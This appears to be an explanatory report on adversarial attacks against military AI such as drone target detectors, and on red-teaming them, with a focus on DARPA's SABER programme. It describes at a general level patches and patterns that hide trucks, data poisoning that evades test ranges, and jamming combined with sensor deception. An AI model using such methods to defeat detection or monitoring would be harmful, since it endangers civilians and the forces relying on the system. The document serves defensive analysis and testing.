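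Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem when the software checks often. Suppose a drone flies for 20 minutes, checks for an attack once a second and returns home at the first alarm. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 1,200 checks is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, so about 70% of missions would end early even if no enemy attacked.

To keep that loss to 10%, the detector could raise no more than about one false alarm in 11,000 checks. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but less than if the checks were independent, because an object that causes one false alarm, such as a strange-looking shed, is still in the picture a second later.

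Suppose the designers have achieved the 10% rate. Without an attack, the drone completes 75% of its missions, and under attack it completes 5%. The detector catches 90% of attacks. The table shows the mission success rate for different responses to an alarm.

| Response to an alarm | No missions attacked | 10% attacked | 50% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 75% | 68% | 40% |
| Return home | 68% | 61% | 34% |
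| Fallback that succeeds 15% of the time | 69% | 64% | 42% |
| Fallback that succeeds 50% of the time | 73% | 70% | 59% |

A drone that returns home at every alarm completes fewer missions than a drone with no detector, no matter how often the enemy attacks. The detector may still be worth having, because the drone survives and doesn't strike the wrong vehicle. With the 15% fallback, the detector raises the success rate only if the enemy attacks more than 40% of missions, but the threshold is about 6% with the 50% fallback. Improving what the drone does after an alarm can therefore matter more than making the alarm more sensitive.

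### Slowing down, returning or handing over

A fallback mode is the behaviour a system switches to when its AI can no longer be relied on. The National Academies describe a watchdog that takes control when the AI exceeds its limits.

Slowing down gives the software more pictures and a person more time. It suits a ground robot, which can stop in front of a doubtful obstacle. A fixed-wing drone can't stop, but it may be able to circle and look again from another side. But an attacker may want the robot to slow down if it then stops where guns can reach it.

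Returning home saves the vehicle if it can find the way and has enough fuel. Under jamming, it may have to navigate from stored terrain pictures, which means the decision relies on a vision system again. Many single-use drones can't return, so their equivalent is to crash in an empty field.

Handing control to a person is often the best choice when the radio link works, but the person needs current information and enough time to understand it. If the drone hands over control three seconds before impact, a pilot who has been watching five other drones can do little.

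An opponent may deliberately trigger the fallback. If a garish square beside the road makes every drone turn back, the opponent can stop the mission without the harder work of designing a pattern that fools the model. A drone's response to a suspected attack should therefore depend on its mission. A strike drone over a road with civilian traffic should probably break off when in doubt, while a surveillance drone can mark the picture as suspect and keep filming.

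A bad fallback can do more damage than the attack. In a study by Homaei and colleagues, data-collecting drones lost more data by reusing old reports than by accepting false ones.

### Human review

In RAND's imagined operation, people review only the objects that the AI reports. Reviewers who work this way can catch decoys but not hidden trucks, because nobody checks the pictures in which the AI found nothing.

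Raff and colleagues recommend that people also check a random sample of a model's answers. If careful analysts examine 300 randomly chosen pictures in which the software found nothing, and they find no hidden truck, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pictures contain one. At 30 seconds per picture, this takes two and a half hours. It is a reasonable daily check for new enemy tricks, but the results come too late to help with any particular strike. It can also miss rare attacks. If one picture in a thousand contains a hidden truck, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one.

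Review before a strike has to be much faster. A drone that recognises a target at one kilometre and flies at 30 metres a second arrives in 33 seconds. If one person supervises six drones and all of them report a target at once, that person has less than six seconds for each. The supervisor would have to spend that time looking at the picture itself, because an AI label such as "truck, 0.85" gives no sign of an attack.

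There is little evidence about how well people catch deliberate errors under time pressure. The National Academies found in 2023 that researchers did not understand well how adversarial attacks affect people and AI working together. A force that cites human approval as a safeguard should therefore measure how many planted errors its operators catch in the time they would have on a real mission.

### Varying the approach

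A unit can make attacks harder without changing any software. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone trying to hide an object can't control the angle from which the other side films it or how large it appears in the picture. A unit loses this advantage if its drones always follow the same road at the same height.

Suppose a pattern fools a drone from a quarter of all directions. If the drivers know where the drone will come from, they can turn the pattern that way and hide the truck every time. If the drone chooses its direction at random, the pattern fools it 25% of the time. Two drones that fly in together are also both fooled 25% of the time, but if they choose their directions independently, both are fooled only about 6% of the time.

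The method should work particularly well against the umbrellas that draw drones closer, because a person has to point the umbrella to within about 5 degrees of the camera and can't do that for two drones on opposite sides. It does little against stripes that cover the whole truck. The longer route also uses more battery power and may take the drone past air defences.

### Speed of recovery

Some attacks will succeed despite these defences, and the force then has to repair the damage. Zhang and colleagues compare this to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis repeatedly introduced radio and radar devices and found ways to defeat each other's. They conclude that a force had to be quick to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one.

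They divide recovery from an attack on AI into stages with different timescales.

| Stage | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
| Developing a software patch, countermeasure or new tactic | Days to weeks |
| Distributing a software update | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

An invented example shows why recovering quickly from an attack may matter more than resisting it. The enemy introduces a new attack every 90 days, and each one works until the force recovers. An ordinary model succeeds in 75% of missions when there is no attack and 25% during one. A more resistant model succeeds in 70% without an attack and 50% during one.

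| Model | Days to recover | Average success over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 60 | 57% |
| Ordinary | 60 | 42% |
| Resistant | 10 | 68% |
| Ordinary | 10 | 69% |

The resistant model does much better than the ordinary one when recovery takes 60 days, but the two are almost equal when it takes 10. A force that uses the ordinary model and recovers within 33 days does better than one that uses the resistant model and takes 60.

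Most of the possible time savings are in the early stages. Noticing the attack in 2 days instead of 50 greatly reduces the average, while sending an update in 2 hours instead of 12 hardly changes it. The daily sample of 300 pictures may therefore help more than faster software distribution. A unit can also act before the engineers have finished, for example by changing its angle of approach or loading a reserve model.

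The comparison with radio warfare has weaknesses. Jamming often appeared as noise on a radar operator's screen, while a hidden truck leaves no trace. Zhang and colleagues also write that updating a model is often trivial once someone has discovered the attack. That seems optimistic for striped trucks, because retraining may require thousands of new pictures and each round gives the opponent another chance to poison the data. A hurried update may also introduce new mistakes.

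Recovery does not help if the battle is over before the repair is ready. If a force launches 100 drones in one raid and a new pattern defeats them all, a repair two days later will not save that raid. Resistance therefore matters most for weapons that a force will use rarely or all at once.

### Does the model itself have to be robust?

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need robust models, because they can manage the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model. They support this with a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a mistake caused by an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that none succeeds on the robust one. Their break-even condition can then take this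 form:

cₐ·p·(A − z) = cₙ·(1 − p)·z

The left side is the damage that robustness prevents, and the right side is the damage from the additional ordinary mistakes. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the condition becomes z = p·A. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The benefit must also justify the computing needed for robust training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times as much as usual.

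The alternatives Raff and colleagues suggest are mostly ordinary precautions. A company can restrict who may submit inputs, add handwritten rules, audit a sample of answers and retrain often enough that an attack soon goes out of date. In one case they discuss, researchers put a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition. They argue that the operator could crop the patch out of the picture, and that a person wearing such a hat attracts attention.

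The argument is persuasive for many companies, but under the same formula a robust model is often the better choice in war. The top robust model on CIFAR-10 is right 73.7% of the time under attack and 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on unaltered pictures. If the ordinary model fails under every attack and all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice once attackers alter about 7% of the pictures. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm, for example because a drone hits a bus, the threshold falls below 1%. Attacks on a translation service may never be that frequent, but an army can cover all its trucks with tarpaulins.

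Raff and colleagues make an exception for governments, whose opponents are states with enormous resources. They also found that robust methods are most useful after a data theft, or when users receive a copy of the model that they can take apart. For example, researchers defeated the antivirus product Cylance after studying a copy that anyone could buy. A strike drone also puts a copy of its model within the enemy's reach. The National Academies consider attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to be practical against properly protected Air Force systems, but the unencrypted Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia show that not every force protects its models.

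The best reply to Raff and colleagues is that a system depends more on its model's first answer when it must act alone under jamming. Without a radio link, nobody can review the target, take over the controls or send an update, and a drone can't get another drone's view from a different side. It still has its checks at several sizes, its tracker and any fallback it can carry out by itself, but all of these depend on the same camera and often on the same model.

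This is a good reason to want a robust model, but current methods may not provide one. They work best against slight changes to every pixel, but the drone over the road faces paint, printed sheets and plywood. For now, a force would probably gain more by training its model on aerial footage of such objects and testing it against patterns computed to defeat that model.

Before launch, an operator can also limit the drone to one stretch of road for half an hour, and ordinary software can reject any target shorter than six metres or outside that stretch. These rules work without a link to the operator, and a printed pattern can't change the drone's map or clock. They can keep the drone from hitting a school bus in the next village, but they won't help it find a truck it has missed.

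## Testing military AI systems by attacking them

Defences whose effectiveness has been measured can still fail against attacks designed for them, so the most direct way to test a military AI system is to let skilled people attack it. An AI red team is a group authorised to attack an AI system as an opponent would, to find its weaknesses. Armed forces have long used red teams against their computer networks but have barely begun to use them against the AI in drones and vehicles.

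### Why laboratory results don't settle the risk

In most published experiments, the testers control exactly what the model receives and have a copy of its parameters. An attacker in the field usually has neither advantage. Bastian warns in the solicitation for DARPA's SABER programme that laboratory results may mislead armed forces because they leave out how an attacker would obtain the parameters and deliver the attack to the model.

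In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a 2022 workshop of security and AI specialists, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) also argue that much of the research assumes an attacker who can change individual pixels, so more likely kinds of attack may get too little attention.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pattern computed from the drone's own model hides a truck in 90% of laboratory trials. The truck drivers have a 30% chance of getting a copy of the model, and a printed pattern keeps its effect outdoors 40% of the time. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 11%. If drivers without a copy use a substitute model, and patterns computed on it work in 20% of laboratory trials, this adds about 6 percentage points, and the total is still far below 90%.

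Laboratory results can also understate the risk, because they usually cover one attack on one model. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that testers had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. If an opponent tries four independent attacks on a drone and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 59%. So even if a published success rate is an upper bound for that attack in the field, as DARPA suggests, the danger to the whole system may be higher.

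### From GARD to SABER

DARPA announced an earlier programme in this field, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. GARD worked mainly on defences and left behind public tools for testing them. Armory is a test bed that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started, is a library of attacks and defences. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes.

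An engineer can use these tools to check whether a defence works on stored pictures. They don't help a tester get into a drone's database or find out whether a patch works from a moving aircraft. Bastian includes the toolbox on a briefing slide about gaps in AI red-teaming, and states there that no adequate tools exist for this work in operational conditions. TrojAI, the intelligence programme that scanned finished models for backdoors, didn't test whole weapons either.

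The same briefing compares AI tests with the Pentagon's six-phase tests of ordinary cybersecurity. In the first two phases, testers establish what security the system needs and where an attacker could get in. In the third, they look for weaknesses together with the system's developers, and in the fourth, they attack the system while it is still in development. The last two phases test it in operational conditions, first with its owners' cooperation and then by attacking it as a realistic enemy would. For AI, the briefing shows only rough versions of the first three phases. It adds that the Pentagon has no test ground for AI red teams that combine physical and digital attacks, and no proper guidelines for certifying such teams.

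### How SABER works

SABER is a 24-month programme to build such a red team and test it on two existing systems, a self-driving off-road vehicle and a rotary-wing drone. Companies develop and combine the attack tools, and a government team uses them. The tools cover all four attack vectors, from physical objects to radio emissions. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says that researchers haven't fully explored how an enemy could combine such methods to do real harm.

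Under DARPA's solicitation, the red team gets no database passwords, sensor backdoors or model parameters before the attack. To alter training pictures, it first has to gain access to where the defender stores them. Each system comes with its own process for retraining the model, so the red team can try poisoning as well as patches. DARPA told bidders it couldn't guarantee that the defenders would train on the poisoned data, an uncertainty that makes the test more realistic.

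DARPA also told bidders that it would vary how much the red team knows, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. This seems to contradict the solicitation, but both kinds of test are useful. A test without prior access measures whether an opponent could carry out the whole attack. Repeating the same attack with access to the model's parameters would measure how much a stolen model helps an attacker. RAND's researchers could estimate this only with a small classifier and public pictures.

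| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed on the way to a goal | Make reconnaissance and strike missions fail |
| Expected sensors | Visible-light and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Visible-light camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Movement | Along the ground, constrained | In three dimensions, unconstrained |
| Where the attacker can expect it | On predictable paths | From any direction |

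The vehicle has more kinds of sensor to check against one another, but the attacker knows better where it will go. Average speed is a sensible measure because an attack can help an enemy without stopping the vehicle for good. At 20 kilometres an hour, a 10-kilometre trip takes 30 minutes. Five false obstacles that each stop the vehicle for three minutes raise this to 45 minutes and give an enemy five chances to fire at a stationary target. But average speed wouldn't reflect the harm from an attack that sends the vehicle down the wrong track at full speed, so the testers also need to record whether it reached its goal.

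In the drone exercise, the red team can combine attacks in a way that laboratory studies of patches don't. The briefing suggests that the team could first use jamming to take away human control, then feed the drone misleading sensor data when the person who might have noticed the mistake can no longer step in.

### Four experiments in nine months

Each exercise lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses existing tools and sets a baseline. DARPA wants the red team's effectiveness score, which combines damage, time and cost, to be 10% above the baseline in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

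These targets measure the attackers' progress, and a team can meet them without doing more damage. Suppose the first attack cuts a drone's success rate by a fifth and uses half the maximum time and half the maximum cost. If damage counts for half of the score and time and cost for a quarter each, the team can reach the 40% target with an equally damaging attack that takes about a quarter of the original time and money. That result is useful because a cheaper attack is easier to repeat, but a commander also needs the mission success rates behind the score.

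A week also limits how much the team can learn. Suppose a drone completes 8 of 10 missions without an attack and 5 of 10 during one. Even if the attack had no effect, the attacked drone would do at least that much worse by chance in about one in six such tests. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall in the completion rate from 80% to 50%, the team would need about 40 flights with the attack and 40 without, or about 11 a day for a week. Testing the attack at four levels of knowledge would take about 200 flights, or 29 a day, not including flights to test a second attack or different weather.

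DARPA argues that the vehicle and the drone are different enough that methods effective on both would also work on new systems. Two systems are only weak evidence for that claim. The programme covers rotary-wing drones, so it doesn't directly test fixed-wing strike drones. DARPA also told bidders to assume that its test systems wouldn't operate as swarms.

### Contracts and results

DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, but the first contracts came in February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports awards of $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for attacks that use physical objects. Its partner, Scientific Systems Company, specialises in autonomous systems.

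The three contracts total about $12.6 million. HigherGov estimates an average of 11 full-time staff on the Lockheed Martin contract (*HR001126CE029*) and 9 on BAE's. DARPA may have awarded other contracts, and the government team has its own costs, but a hostile state could spend far more on attacking a weapon it expected to face.

DARPA told bidders that SABER is for assessing vulnerabilities, not for defence, so the headline about "defending" military AI is misleading. The red team will tell the owners of the vehicle and the drone what it finds, but the programme does not include making either more robust.

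DARPA had published no results from SABER by early October 2026. If the programme began with the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. On that schedule, at most two of the eight experiments would have taken place by October. DARPA's programme page describes the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield as largely unknown.

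### Why the choice of models matters

SABER covers discriminative models, such as those that recognise objects or judge whether ground is passable, but not generative ones. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that companies were already testing language models but gave little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

Armed forces have meanwhile continued to adopt language models. CBS News (2026), reporting from African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, cited several military and industry sources who said operators used Anthropic's Claude to question the Maven system about battlefield data. An officer said one decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target. Civilian red teams can test whether Claude follows instructions hidden in a document, but those tests don't show whether an officer with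 three minutes to decide would notice that Claude had left out a report. A test like SABER's could measure this if it included the assistant, its data feeds and the officer.

### The National Academies' advice to the Air Force

In a 2023 review, the National Academies found that research on benchmark image datasets was inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. They advised the Air Force to fund research on two kinds of opponent. The first uses camouflage, concealment and denial to mislead a model or influence its training, without breaking into any computers. The second breaks into computers first and then attacks the AI in a range of ways.

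According to the review, most of the danger is likely to come from the second kind, and strong cybersecurity is the first line of defence. The review recommends "zero trust" for all the Air Force's AI systems, which means that every user, device and program has to prove its identity and its right to each piece of data, even inside the network. At the time, the Pentagon was applying zero trust only to its enterprise systems.

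Zero trust would make it harder to steal a model or change its training data. Its authentication checks can also establish that a picture came from a drone's own camera, but a truck in the picture may still be under a tarpaulin patterned to fool the model. For such a drone, the National Academies are too optimistic in suggesting that zero trust could cover much, if not all, of the ways to attack an AI system.

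According to the review, an enemy probably could not get full access to a well-protected model, but an attack developed on a more accessible model may still work against it. SABER's tests at different levels of attacker knowledge could help show how much secrecy protects a model.

Testers also need to know what the system is for. The National Academies note that a strike system may need high precision, so that it rarely hits the wrong thing, while a surveillance system may need high recall, so that it misses little. Tests with hidden trucks are therefore especially important for surveillance systems, and tests with decoys for strike drones.

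### Rules in the United States and elsewhere

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, already provides for tests that take an opponent into account. The January 2023 version, which the National Academies quote, makes the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for judging whether weapons have met the standards for testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". This applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under that director's oversight, but not to an assistant that only plans routes or summarises reports.

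The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, is broader. It gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address threats such as tampering with models, prompt injection, model extraction and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing and monitoring. The act also calls for a security framework for companies that supply AI to the department. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the June deadline. The threats named in the act are mostly digital, so a policy limited to them wouldn't require anyone to test a drone against trucks painted to fool it.

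Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. The same month, the British government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners include the ministry's research laboratory. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI. These are policies and research efforts, not field exercises like SABER, though allied forces may run such exercises in secret. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to withstand poisoned data and inputs designed to cause errors, but it exempts those used exclusively for military purposes.

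### Attacks that nobody tried

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that the system withstood the attack the red team tried. Somebody may still find a new attack that works, as happened after each repair to the Go program KataGo.

Nobody can test for every hidden trigger. The National Academies suggest instead testing the software that monitors the model. Testers plant their own backdoor, trigger it, and check whether the monitoring software detects the change and responds. This is a practical way to find faulty monitoring software, but software that detects sudden drops in performance may still miss a trigger that hides only one truck from the model.

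An opponent can also prepare for the test. Bastian's solicitation gives the example of poisoned training data that makes a model fail in one kind of environment but still perform well on test ranges. If the Army tests its vehicle in an American desert, it won't find a weakness that appears only in a snowy forest. The National Academies add that an opponent who obtains the test data can look for attacks the tests don't cover, and one who can change the data can remove an important situation from the test. A force should therefore guard its test pictures as carefully as its training pictures and vary where it tests.

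### Findings that stay secret

Participants in SABER's exercises need a security clearance at the SECRET level or above, and DARPA has to approve anything they publish. A public report explaining how to stop a drone would help the people the drone is meant to find. DARPA also includes ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones in the programme's scope. The National Academies recommend classifying such research at an appropriate level because opponents' systems may have the same weaknesses.

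If the red team finds a weakness in a widely used detector and keeps it secret, an ally or another branch of the forces may go on flying drones with that detector and learn of the weakness only when an enemy exploits it. Musser and colleagues found that organisations, even outside the military, rarely shared what they knew about attacks on AI and lacked a trusted forum for doing so. A force could tell allies which model is affected, under what conditions it fails and how to reduce the risk, without revealing how to compute the pattern that fools it. But even a warning that a detector fails at short range helps an opponent find the weakness, so the force has to weigh the chance of a leak against the number of users it can protect.

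### Updates after the test

A red team's results apply to the version of the model it attacked. If a force retrains its drones' model every month, the model will change eight times between the first and last experiments of a nine-month exercise. Musser and colleagues note that weaknesses in frequently retrained models can be short-lived, and that attacks and repairs may not carry over between versions of a model adapted for different devices. An update may therefore remove a weakness by accident or bring back one that engineers had repaired.

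DARPA says it wants SABER to lead to more than one-off checks, and the long-term aim given in the briefing is software that recommends which attacks to try on a given system. Until then, a force can save the video from each red-team attack and run every new version of the model on it before release. This costs little and would show whether a repaired weakness had returned. It can't show how the mission would have ended with the new model, because the drone might have turned earlier and filmed the truck from another side. The force would still need to repeat some of the attacks in flight, especially after it changed a camera or the software that steers the drone.
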